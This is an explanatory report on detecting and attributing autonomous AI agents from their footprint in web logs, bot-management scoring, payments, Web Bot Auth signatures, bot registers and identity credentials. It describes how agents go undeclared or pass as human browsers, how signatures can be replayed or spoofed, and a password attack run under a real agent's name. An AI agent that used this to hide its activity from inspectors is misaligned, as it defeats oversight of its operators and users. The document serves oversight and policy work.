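# Detecting autonomous AI agents through their footprint in web traffic, payments and services

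## What counts as an AI agent's footprint, and who can see it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, most often a web browser. Someone asks for a flight or a pair of headphones, and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and sometimes pays. The harness is the software that connects the model to the browser and performs the actions it picks. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. Most of what an agent does passes through services that belong to someone else, and those services keep records, such as a web server's log of a visit or a bank's record of a payment. The agent's footprint is the set of such records that its operator does not control.

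Suppose a country bars one class of agents, such as those that run for days without a person approving their steps, and an inspector has to find out whether anyone is running one. She cannot enter the developers' data centres or read their logs, but she can ask websites, payment firms and other services for their records. Whether those records are enough depends on which company recorded what. To see this, we can follow an agent as it visits an online shop, opens an account and buys headphones with its user's card.

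### The records of one purchase

The shop's web server logs every request, usually with the time, the network (IP) address it came from, the page it asked for and the user-agent string, a short text in which the visiting software names itself. Scripts in the page can also record the window size and the timing of clicks and keystrokes, but only if the visitor runs them. Requests that go straight to an API, an interface built for programs, may never trigger these scripts, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). Some agents skip web pages and call a service's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. In *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026), DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, measured peaks of nearly 500,000 such requests a day across its customers.

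Many shops route their web traffic through a network firm to speed up delivery and absorb attacks. Visitors connect to the firm's machines, so the firm can see how the visiting software set up the encrypted connection, a detail few shops keep. The firm also sees traffic to many sites, so it can notice when a visitor that looks ordinary to one shop has visited hundreds of others in the same hour. These firms often sell bot management software, which scores visitors as human or automated and decides how to treat them. The scoring relies on fingerprints, combinations of technical or behavioural features that tend to identify the software behind a visit.

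When an agent opens an account, the account provider (the shop itself, or a separate company whose login the shop accepts) stores the name, email address and perhaps phone number that the agent typed in, and the times and network addresses of later logins. Agents often skip this step. HUMAN Security, another seller of detection, reported in the August 2026 edition of its monthly *State of Agentic Traffic* that login pages' share of agent requests had fallen from 7% to 5.5% in a month, while account pages' share had risen to 7.1%. HUMAN tentatively suggests that people sign in themselves and then let the agent take over. If so, the account provider has a record of a person's login followed by an agent's activity.

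The card issuer knows more about the person than the other companies do. It normally knows who the cardholder is, because it had to establish that before issuing the card. It sees the least of the visit, recording the merchant, the amount, the time and the card, plus whatever the merchant passes on about the device. It does not see which pages the agent looked at or, as a rule, that there was an agent. So one company tends to hold the evidence that a machine was at work and another the name of the person behind it, and the inspector needs to combine the two.

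Much agent activity never reaches a payment. In October 2026, 85% of the agent requests HUMAN recorded were for product and search pages and 1.9% were for checkout and payment pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Because a single purchase involves many page requests, the share of tasks that reach a checkout must be higher than 1.9%, though reaching a checkout page does not mean that the agent placed an order. An agent that only looks things up may leave records only with the website and its network firm, and those records may go unread. When DataDome tested popular websites with ten kinds of simulated bot, 65.3% of the sites detected none of them, Help Net Security reported.

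### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Most AI-related traffic comes from software that only reads. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk to build models, and page fetchers retrieve a particular page so that a chatbot can answer someone's question. Agents click, fill in forms and buy things. One company may run all three types under separate names. OpenAI, for example, has a crawler called GPTBot, a fetcher called ChatGPT-User and an agent called ChatGPT Agent. A rule on autonomous agents presumably does not cover a chatbot that looks up a train time, so the inspector has to distinguish between the types.

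The firms that publish traffic figures classify AI traffic differently. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) has a separate category for systems that navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. The *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, a French technology group that sells bot protection, divides AI traffic into crawlers and "fetchers", and counts anything that acts on a user's prompt as a fetcher. DataDome includes crawlers among "AI agents".

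Agents also differ in how openly they identify themselves. A declared agent tells the service it visits what it is. An undeclared agent does not, whether or not it is trying to hide. For example, a browser with a built-in AI assistant may identify itself as an ordinary browser because the underlying software is one. A concealed agent is an undeclared agent whose operator tries to make it pass for a human user. It differs from other undeclared agents in its operator's intent, which server logs do not record.

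An agent that declares itself can still go unnoticed by some observers. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, signs its requests cryptographically, and HUMAN used those signatures to verify it. But Meta tells users in an engineering post, quoted by Search Engine Journal, that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to the sites it visits. A shop that does not check signatures may therefore mistake Muse for a human customer.

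An agent's footprint also depends on where its browser runs. A local agent, such as Perplexity's Comet or Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, works in a browser on the user's own machine, so it shares the user's network address and often their logged-in sessions. A cloud agent, such as Muse, works in a browser on a provider's servers. In a sample that DataDome examined, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the addresses of its hosted browser, Claude-Agent, so sites can check them, but that requests its programming tool Claude Code sends from users' own devices remain unverified.

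HUMAN does not sort its monthly figures into local and cloud agents, but readers can do so roughly. In August 2026, two local agents, Comet and the Claude extension, made about 63% of the agent requests that HUMAN saw. By October, Muse and ChatGPT Agent, which both run on their providers' servers, made about 75%. The Claude extension still sent 30% more requests in October than in September, although its share halved. Cloud agents are also easier to recognise, so the real shift towards them may be smaller than the shift in HUMAN's counts.

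### What a check can establish

A check on a visitor may be trying to answer any of four questions, and they get harder down the list.

1. Is the visitor automated?
2. Is it an AI agent?
3. Which product or model is it?
4. Who is responsible for it?

Bot management was developed to detect automated traffic, which it does with some false alarms. Telling an AI agent from an ordinary script is harder because both may control the same browser through the same tools. A fixed program that tests stolen passwords and an assistant that checks its user's order can send the same request for a login page. Any visible difference is in the order, speed and context of a whole series of requests.

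The product behind an agent is sometimes easy to identify, since Muse carries a signature and Comet has recognisable traits, but a product name can also mislead. Browserbase, which accounted for 2% of the agent requests HUMAN counted in August, hosts browsers for other people's agents, so its name in a record identifies the host rather than the agent. The model is harder to identify than the product, because the same harness can run different models and a provider can swap the model inside a product without changing anything a website would notice. A rule that bars agents built on certain models is therefore probably much harder to check from footprints than a rule that bars a named product.

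It is difficult to establish who is responsible for an agent, partly because "operator" can refer to several parties. With a consumer agent, the user who set the task and the company that hosts the browser could each be called the operator. (HUMAN's reports use "operator" for the AI company whose product made the request, a narrower meaning than the one used here.) A website can seldom identify the responsible party from its own logs. The account provider, the card issuer or the agent's provider may have that information, but the inspector would need a legal means of asking them for it.

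The difference between these questions matters when a vendor claims to "detect AI agents". The vendor may mean only that the product separates software from people, or that it recognises a list of well-known assistants. In either case, the inspector still could not tell whether an unfamiliar automated visitor belongs to the class her rule bars.

### Older signals and what they depend on

Websites have long relied on three signals that work reasonably well for visitors whose operators want them to be recognised. The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which automated visitors may fetch which parts of the site. Compliance is voluntary, and even well-known visitors make exceptions. ChatGPT-User, for example, may bypass the file when a person asked for the page. Search Engine Journal advises site owners not to treat a robots.txt rule as an access control.

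The user-agent string is no more reliable, because the visitor writes it and can write anything. In *The AI Traffic Report* (2026), DataDome counted 16.4 million requests in early 2026 that falsely carried the name of Meta's training crawler, and found that nearly 2.4% of requests in the name of PerplexityBot were fraudulent. Scrapers borrow these names because many sites admit familiar crawlers. When DataDome's researchers sent requests under false agent names to roughly 700,000 of the world's most visited websites, most granted full access. Agents that pose as ordinary browsers matter more to the inspector, and sending a browser's string takes no more skill than sending Meta's.

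Lists of network addresses are better evidence, though limited. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the addresses their bots use, and a visitor cannot easily fake one, because the website sends its reply to the address given in the request. A match is therefore decent confirmation that a declared cloud agent is genuine. But the lists cover only companies that publish them, and they miss local agents, which use their users' own connections. Lists of suspect addresses, such as those of data centres, miss bots that connect from elsewhere. Chang (2026), in *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age*, a post for Thales, observes that malicious bots now work through residential connections and legitimate browsers, which makes address reputation of little use for detecting them.

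### How much agent traffic there is

The largest recent count comes from DataDome, which recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests across its network in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the previous quarter. Half of them came from two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers, DataDome's category for software that acts on pages, made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. These are agents in the sense used here, and their September requests were about 0.7% of DataDome's monthly average of just over 8 billion.

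Agents' share is small in other counts too. HUMAN put agents at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic (not of all traffic) in December 2025. It also reported growth of 7,851% over the year, roughly eightyfold, but warned that the starting point was very low. The rise has continued, and HUMAN counted about eight times as many agent requests in October 2026 as in August. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) counted visitors instead of requests and found that 0.2% of 9.8 million were agents. Packer sells agent detection and would benefit from a higher figure, so this finding deserves some extra weight.

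| Count | Period | Whose traffic | Automated share | Agents that act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security | December 2025 | HUMAN's customers | no comparable figure | 1.7% of AI-driven traffic |
| Thales | 2025 | Sites and applications Thales protects | 53% of traffic | Within "fetchers", 15% of detectable AI traffic |
| DataDome, via Help Net Security | July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 75,000 customer sites | 26.5% of traffic | no separate figure |
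| DataDome, via Help Net Security | September 2026 | DataDome's customers | no comparable figure | 58.2 million requests |
| Packer | 30 days, published November 2026 | Hundreds of client domains | 44% of visitors | 0.2% of visitors |

Estimates of the automated share of web traffic depend heavily on whose customers a firm counts. Thales puts bots at 53% of traffic and DataDome puts them at half that, for periods that overlap by six months. Fastly, which delivers web content, reported about 29% for the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fastly report finds bot traffic now makes up nearly a third* (2025). In Thales's data, bot traffic overtook human traffic in 2024, but Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network firm Cloudflare, announced the same crossover in June 2026. Companies that buy bot protection probably already have a bot problem, and none of these customer lists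 is a representative sample of the internet. HUMAN has around 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), and more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN saw in 2025 went to retail, media and travel.

Thales reported that the AI-driven bot attacks it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day in 2025. But Thales notes in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots that year, so some of the increase may come from better counting.

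The larger problem for the inspector is the agents that go undetected. Estimating the number of agent visits from a count of flagged visits requires the detector's recall, the share of agent visits it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged visits that really come from agents. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the agents that went unnoticed. Packer counts named assistants such as Muse, so his 0.2% excludes privately built agents. DataDome says that 80% of AI agents do not properly identify themselves, but that figure includes crawlers, and a firm can calculate it only for visitors it recognised by some other means. Thales limits its AI figures to "detectable or declared" software and asserts that a much larger portion of AI-driven automation remains unverified. That may well be true, but Thales gives no measurement for it and sells protection against such traffic.

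## Checking agents that identify themselves with signed requests

It makes sense for the inspector to check declared agents first, because they are the easiest to deal with. If she can confirm that an agent is what it claims to be, she knows which company to ask about it and can keep the harder methods for other visitors. A user-agent string cannot confirm this, so some agents now sign their requests cryptographically under a draft internet standard called Web Bot Auth.

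An agent with a confirmed name may still belong to the class that the rule bars.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth relies on public-key signatures. The signer's software generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone who has the public key can check that the signature and the message match. The check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

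HTTP Message Signatures, a standard published in February 2024, sets out how to sign web requests. Web Bot Auth adds rules for automated visitors. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the current version of those rules. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

Suppose the agent buying headphones belongs to a company that owns the domain agent.example. The company first publishes its public key in a file on that domain, at a location that is the same on every domain. Only the domain's owner should control that location, so the owner in effect vouches for any key found there.

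For each request, the agent's software must sign the name of the site it is visiting, either alone or as part of the full page address. It must also sign a header called Signature-Agent, which gives the address where the public key can be found. The signature must also include its creation and expiry times, an identifier for the key and a tag that marks it as Web Bot Auth. The software can also choose to sign the type of request and the particular page.

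The table takes apart a signed request for the headphones page. Its layout and times follow an example in the draft.

| Part of the request | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request line | GET /headphones | The agent asks to read the headphones page. The signature in this example does not cover this line. |
| Host | shop.example | The site the agent is visiting. The signature covers it. |
| Signature-Agent | The secure (HTTPS) address of agent.example | Where the shop can find the public key. The signature covers this too. |
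| Signature-Input: covered parts | "@authority" "signature-agent" | The list of signed parts. "@authority" is the standard's term for the site's name. |
| Signature-Input: created | 1700000000 | 14 November 2023, 22:13:20 UTC, as a count of seconds since 1970. |
| Signature-Input: expires | 1700011111 | About three hours and five minutes later. |
| Signature-Input: keyid | ba3e64== | A code computed from the public key, so that the shop can pick the right one (a placeholder here). |
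| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature. |
| Signature | abc== | The signature itself (also a placeholder). |

When the request arrives, the shop, or the network firm in front of it, reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the key file from agent.example over an encrypted connection. It keeps a copy of the file for later visits. It then picks the key that matches the identifier, checks the signature against the parts of the request it covers, and confirms that the expiry time has not passed.

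The shop has to store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key on its own domain, wait for the shop to fetch it, and then sign requests with that key while giving agent.example as its address. The shop would recognise the key and credit the visit to the wrong company.

Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request is verified if everything matches, invalid if the signature, key or times fail the check, and unverified if the shop cannot decide, for example because it could not reach the key file. The inspector needs the shop's logs to keep these results apart, because an unverified request may come from an honest agent whose provider had an outage. To repeat the check herself months later, she would also need the signed headers and the key from that time, since companies replace their keys.

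### What stops someone from reusing a copied signature

Someone who obtains a signed request could try to send it again. The signature covers the site's name, so a signature made for one site fails at any other. A dishonest shop therefore cannot use the signatures it receives to impersonate the agent at a bank.

The expiry time limits how long a copied request works at the shop itself. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare advises roughly a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

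Until the signature expires, its protection against reuse depends on what the agent signed. The signature in the table covers only the site and the key's address, so for three hours anyone with a copy could attach it to any request to the shop, including a login attempt. If the agent had also signed the page and the type of request, a copy would work only for reading the headphones page. The signature would cover the contents of a submitted form only if the agent also added a digest of them and signed it.

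A shop can also refuse to accept the same signature twice. To allow this, the agent includes a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the shop rejects any nonce it has already seen. The draft leaves this optional. Rijo explains that Cloudflare asks for such short expiry times because it does not check for repeated nonces.

Copying a signed request is not easy, because encryption normally protects web traffic in transit. A thief would need access to the agent's machine, the shop or the network firm between them. Theft of the private key would be worse, since the thief could then sign anything. The draft contains no way to revoke a key, so the company can only remove it from the published file. Shops may keep accepting the key until their saved copies expire, which can take a day with the setting in the draft's example.

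### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controls a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It also does not show that the address belongs to a reputable company, because anyone can register a domain, publish a key and produce valid signatures. They can then move to a new domain when the old one gets a bad reputation.

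A valid signature does not establish that the visitor is an AI agent. The draft uses "agent" for any software that makes signed web requests, including curl, a simple download tool. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes more generally that a scripted program can also use an authenticated identity. The inspector therefore cannot conclude from the signature that a language model chose the actions, let alone which model it was.

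The signature also doesn't show whether an agent is acting autonomously. A request from an agent that has run unattended for three days can look just like one that a user approved a second earlier. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, a post for Cloudflare, that control often passes from a person to an agent and back within a session. If a person takes over inside a cloud browser that signs everything, the requests from their own clicks are presumably signed too.

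The signature deliberately doesn't identify the user. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to an individual, for privacy reasons, so a shop may see the same address for every customer of an agent. If the agent uses a browser hosted by another company, the signature may identify the host instead of the agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, signs with its own key, though Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. The draft allows an agent and its hosted browser to each sign the same request. The shop would then see both addresses but have no proof that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

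Finally, the signature does not reveal the agent's purpose. *Web Bot Auth* (2026), a post by the bot-protection vendor Prosopo, points out that a verified agent can still copy a shop's whole catalogue, or behave well for six months and then change what it does.

If a rule forbids agents from running for days without approval, an inspector can't tell from a signature whether an agent complied. The signature does give the inspector an address, and the company at that address may have task records that show whether the agent complied. Other schemes add credentials that name a responsible person.

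Meunier and Major insist that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, and an unsigned request may come from a person, a traditional crawler or an agent whose provider has not adopted the scheme.

### Who signs and who checks

Signing was rare until recently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from residential or local IP addresses. For 21, the survey found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

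Several large companies have since begun to sign their agents' requests. Meta's Muse signs its requests, and Amazon's AgentCore signs its browser traffic. Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, its fetcher for tasks that users start. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still treats this as an experiment. Google advises sites to keep relying on network addresses, user-agent strings and reverse DNS, which looks up the domain an address belongs to.

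Muse and ChatGPT Agent make up most of HUMAN Security's latest count, so a signature check could identify most of the agent traffic that this vendor recognises. However, signatures are probably one reason it recognises these two so well. Local agents are harder to verify this way because users might copy a private key stored on their own machines. The provider would have to protect the key there or sign requests on its own servers.

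Network firms seem to do most of the checking, which saves individual websites the work. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Akamai checks them on its own servers and lets each customer decide whether to admit, challenge, delay or block a verified bot. Payment firms have adopted signed requests too, and Cloudflare worked with Visa on a protocol for agent purchases that builds on them (Cloudflare, 2025).

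The standard is unfinished, and its details may still change. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted it on 1 September 2026. The latest version found as of November 2026 is the first the group has issued, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

The same group is also considering anonymous bot authentication. The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes of the group's July meeting for a proposal on this, the same amount of time as for Web Bot Auth. If sites came to accept anonymous proofs, an inspector could presumably learn less from their logs about which agents had visited.

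### A password attack in an agent's name

Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that falsely claimed to come from a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026), which draws on data from the security firm Cequence, reports that attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The false visits were about one and a half times as numerous as all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week, so counting agent visits by name alone would have greatly overstated agent activity.

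Whether a signature check would have exposed the attack depends on which agent the attackers impersonated, and Pogorelec does not identify it. If that agent signs every request, the marketplace could have rejected the false visits from the start. As far as anyone has reported, the attackers did not have the agent's private key, so they could not have created valid signatures. A copied signature would have worked only if it came from a recent request to the same marketplace.

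If the agent signs only some of its requests, as Google-Agent does, a missing signature is suspicious but not proof. If it signs none, the check is useless.

Even a successful check would not have identified the attackers or kept them out permanently. They could have dropped the agent's name and posed as ordinary browsers, or registered a domain and signed under a new name. If they had directed the genuine agent to try the stolen passwords, its signature would have been valid. Their behaviour revealed the attack, because a visitor is suspicious under any name if it only tries to sign in and always fails.

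Pogorelec also describes the reverse case, in which a real agent looked like a person. The day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, a new stream of automated traffic appeared at a large telecom carrier. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. It signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as a desktop browser.

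A signature check could have linked this traffic to the agent's provider on the first day if the agent signed its requests. Otherwise, the traffic would have stayed among the unsigned visits, along with those of the carrier's human customers. Browser updates gave the carrier other evidence. When a new version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but nearly all of this traffic switched within about 48 hours, which suggests that one company was updating a fleet of cloud browsers.

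### Registers of verified bots

A signature leads to a domain name, but someone still has to work out what is behind it. Network firms keep registers for this purpose. Cloudflare opened its register, BotBase, in July 2026, and it covers crawlers as well as agents. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports that BotBase had passed 800 entries by November and was receiving about 50 applications a week. Only certain business customers can use the full search tool, but Cloudflare's *BotBase* documentation points to a public directory that lists every bot with some of the details.

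Cloudflare gives a bot "Verified" status if it identifies itself honestly and does not abuse its access. The bot can identify itself with a signature or by older means, such as a published list of network addresses. Good behaviour includes obeying robots.txt and limiting requests to a reasonable rate. Cloudflare can withdraw the status from bots that misbehave. Lee and Elmore write that BotBase, unlike the directory it replaced, can also track bots with poor records.

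The register also separates "Direct" from "Intermediary" access, based, according to Cloudflare, on who can operate the bot. This should matter to the inspector because many different users presumably operate under one intermediary's name.

Bot operators supply much of the information in Cloudflare's register. The application form asks them to describe how their bot behaves and how it uses what it reads. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* reports that the yearly number of submissions has grown about sevenfold since 2023 and that an automated system now reviews them. Cloudflare also monitors behaviour on its own network, so the entries don't rest entirely on what operators say. Still, the register is better evidence of whom to contact about a bot than of what the bot does outside that network.

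### The objection that signing is voluntary

Operators who want to avoid identification will not sign. Prosopo expects signatures to cover large, reputable operators, who lose customers when sites block them, and to miss scalpers and scrapers that already pose as people. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest software whose operators want sites to recognise it, and write that it is the wrong choice for an agent whose operator does not want it identified.

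Cloudflare tries to make signing worthwhile. Lee and Elmore argue that operators who are open about their bots should gain access more easily. *BotBase for Operators* adds that Verified status increasingly determines whether sites on Cloudflare's network can easily allow a bot. Easier access will probably persuade more commercial providers to sign, but it offers little to the operator of a concealed agent that already gets in as a human. An operator who is breaking the inspector's rule has another reason not to sign, because signing would put an address linked to the agent in the logs of every site it visits.

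The check also removes few visitors from the inspector's pool. Recognised agents were a tiny fraction of the visitors Packer counted, so nearly all visitors would remain even if every one of those agents signed its requests. Those who remain will include most of the operators she most wants to find. The check is still worth running because it takes little effort and accounts for visits that a bot detector would otherwise flag as suspicious.

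### The objection that network firms become gatekeepers

Anyone can publish a key, but a signature helps an agent only if websites trust the address behind it. Critics worry that Cloudflare will decide which addresses much of the web trusts. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* reports that roughly 20% of all websites use Cloudflare, as do over 80% of those that use a reverse proxy, a service that receives visitors on a site's behalf. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, considers the standard sound but objects that Cloudflare has made itself both the arbiter and the point of entry, which benefits its own business.

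The critics are right that Cloudflare's practice differs from the draft. The draft requires no prior relationship between an agent and the sites it visits, but according to Rijo, Cloudflare counts signed traffic as verified only after the operator has registered its key file with Cloudflare. A small developer with valid signatures may therefore still lack the status that makes access easy.

Cloudflare, which helped design the scheme, replies in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that anyone can implement Web Bot Auth, and describes itself as "one option, not the whole stack". It has also proposed a common format for registers, which list the addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can compile a register, and a website can load several at once (PPC Land, *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*). Cloudflare adds that site owners ultimately decide which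 visitors to admit.

These replies are more convincing about the protocol than about the market. Akamai checks the same signatures on its own network, so Cloudflare cannot shut an agent out of the whole web. But many site owners will probably keep Cloudflare's default settings, which would then determine which agents can reach their sites. An independent register would change this only if many sites chose to use it.

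If more sites required a signature that Cloudflare recognises, fewer honest agents would go unsigned, but Cloudflare would gain more control over access.

This concentration helps the inspector because a few network firms can tell her which declared agents visited sites across a large share of the web. It also makes her dependent on them. If one of these firms misclassifies an agent or refuses to share its records, she would have to collect evidence from websites one at a time, many of which may never have checked a signature.

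## Linking an agent to the person or firm responsible for it

A valid signature lets an inspector trace an agent to a company, such as the owner of agent.example, but it does not show which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed. If a user asks her agent only to compare headphone prices and it buys a pair, the signature is still valid.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, list three things a shop would want to verify: that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. Several proposals would provide evidence for some of these through a credential, a signed digital statement that the agent or its user can present.

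### An identifier for each agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for every instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's session with its history, such as one person's conversation with ChatGPT. Each instance gets its own ID because two instances of the same system can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

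The agent's provider, meaning the company that runs the system for its users, would normally issue the ID. The ID consists of a code for the system, a code for the instance, and further information or links. For this further information, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. The ID can omit the user's name as long as the provider records which account each ID belongs to.

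A service that receives an ID has to guard against three kinds of fraud. An encrypted connection prevents someone from altering the ID in transit, and the provider's signature prevents someone from inventing an ID and attributing it to a reputable provider. To prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the provider has to tie the ID cryptographically to the particular messages of the instance it identifies.

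People who run agents on their own hardware have no provider to issue IDs for those agents. Chan and colleagues imagine an automated service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. Unless the service also checked who was requesting each ID, the IDs would presumably show only that the same agent had come back.

### A signed permission from the user

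South and colleagues start from the user instead. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These protocols let a user sign in to a website with her Google account, or let a calendar app read her airline bookings. An identity provider, such as Google, confirms to the other service who she is. In the headphones example, their scheme would work roughly as follows.

1. The user logs in to her identity provider, which issues a signed token about her.
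2. She registers her agent there, perhaps automatically when she creates it. The agent gets its own token, with an identifier and possibly a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, say, buy one pair of headphones for up to $150 by Friday.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the shop. The shop verifies them, checks that the permission has not expired or been withdrawn, and refuses an order for $200.

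From this, the inspector can identify a person and see what that person authorised. The token's expiry date may even help enforce a rule against agents that run for days without approval. A token that lasts a month shows that the user was willing to leave the agent alone for that long, though not that she did. If a token lasts one hour, someone or something renewed the permission within the hour. Software could do this automatically, so the inspector would need to know whether renewal requires a person.

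The chain of signatures linking an agent to a person is only as reliable as the identity check at its start. South and colleagues allow the link to the person to rest on anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity. If the identity provider accepted a throwaway email address, every signature could be valid and the trail would still end at that address.

Permissions are also hard to write down, because plain language is ambiguous and a long list of rules is tedious to review. South and colleagues recommend restricting which accounts, files and sites an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if someone tricks the agent. They suggest having a language model draft the restrictions and the user approve them, but concede that users may miss errors.

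### Commercial checks and registries

Some companies sell checks under the name "know your agent", adapted from banks' know-your-customer checks. The vendor typically verifies the business or person behind an agent, issues a credential, and tells subscribing services whether it is still valid. The name does not guarantee any particular check, so one vendor might examine a company's registration documents while another confirms only that the company controls a domain. Biometric Update's *OpenID forms group to address silos between AI and identity communities* lists how an agent should assert its identity to outside servers among the areas that remain poorly defined. The inspector should ask what the vendor verified and when, and whether the check covered the agent's users or only the company that built it.

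A registry lets anyone look up such information. Cloudflare's BotBase lists bots and their operators, but a registry can also require a named human. *AICID* (2026) proposes one for AI systems that write scientific papers. To register a system, its operator must log in with an ORCID, the identifier researchers use to track their publications. The public record would give the system's name and version, the operator's ORCID and the creation date, and publishers could add the system's identifier to a paper's metadata.

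The ORCID login requirement is meant to stop automated systems from registering themselves. It proves that someone controls an ORCID account, but not that the account is in that person's real name. A registry record also cannot prove that a particular paper came from the registered system.

### Work at NIST and the OpenID Foundation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still planning its work on linking agents to the people or firms responsible for them. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project. NIST (2026) took comments on the paper until 2 April, including on auditing and on non-repudiation (ensuring that a party cannot later deny an action). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo,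 2026), the abstract of a talk on a planned project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents.

In mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper had "AI".) The centre had released a summary of the responses but not yet a draft project description. The project is meant to help organisations deploy agents securely, so it may do less for an inspector examining a stranger's agent from outside. Durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did would help the inspector, and Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions asked for them.

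The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on AI and identity that informs standards but does not draft them. The group's October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues), discusses agents that pass their authority on to other agents and agents that act for several users, both of which complicate the simple chain from user to agent. In March 2026 the group also answered a separate NIST request about securing agents, according to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026).

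### Proving that there is a person

The opposite approach is to let people prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that an issuer gives to each real person at most once. A government could, for example, offer one to everyone with a tax number. The holder can then show a website that she is a person without revealing who she is. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography.

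An anonymous token lets an issuer vouch for someone without being able to recognise her later. The token is a number that the issuer signs without seeing it, and its holder typically spends it once. In the toy example below, every result is the remainder after division by 55, and a signature is valid if its cube equals the number signed.

1. The user's device picks a token, 23, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 23 by 2³ to get 184, which leaves a remainder of 19, and sends 19 to the issuer.
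2. The issuer checks that the user is a person and signs 19 with its private key. The result is 24, since 24³ leaves a remainder of 19.
3. The device divides 24 by 2. The answer, 12, is the issuer's signature on 23.
4. The user gives the website 23 and 12. The website works out that 12³ is 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 23, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw 19 and 24, and the website saw 23 and 12. Since 19 could have come from other tokens with other blinding numbers, the issuer and the website cannot match their records even if they cooperate. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and at that size only the issuer can feasibly compute signatures. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, includes tokens of this kind.

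A personhood credential has to last longer than one visit. The holder's device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a website the device has a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. The device can also produce a pseudonym that stays the same at one website and differs at every other. A website can then limit each holder to one account and keep out anyone it has banned, but nobody can use the credential to link the holder's activity across sites.

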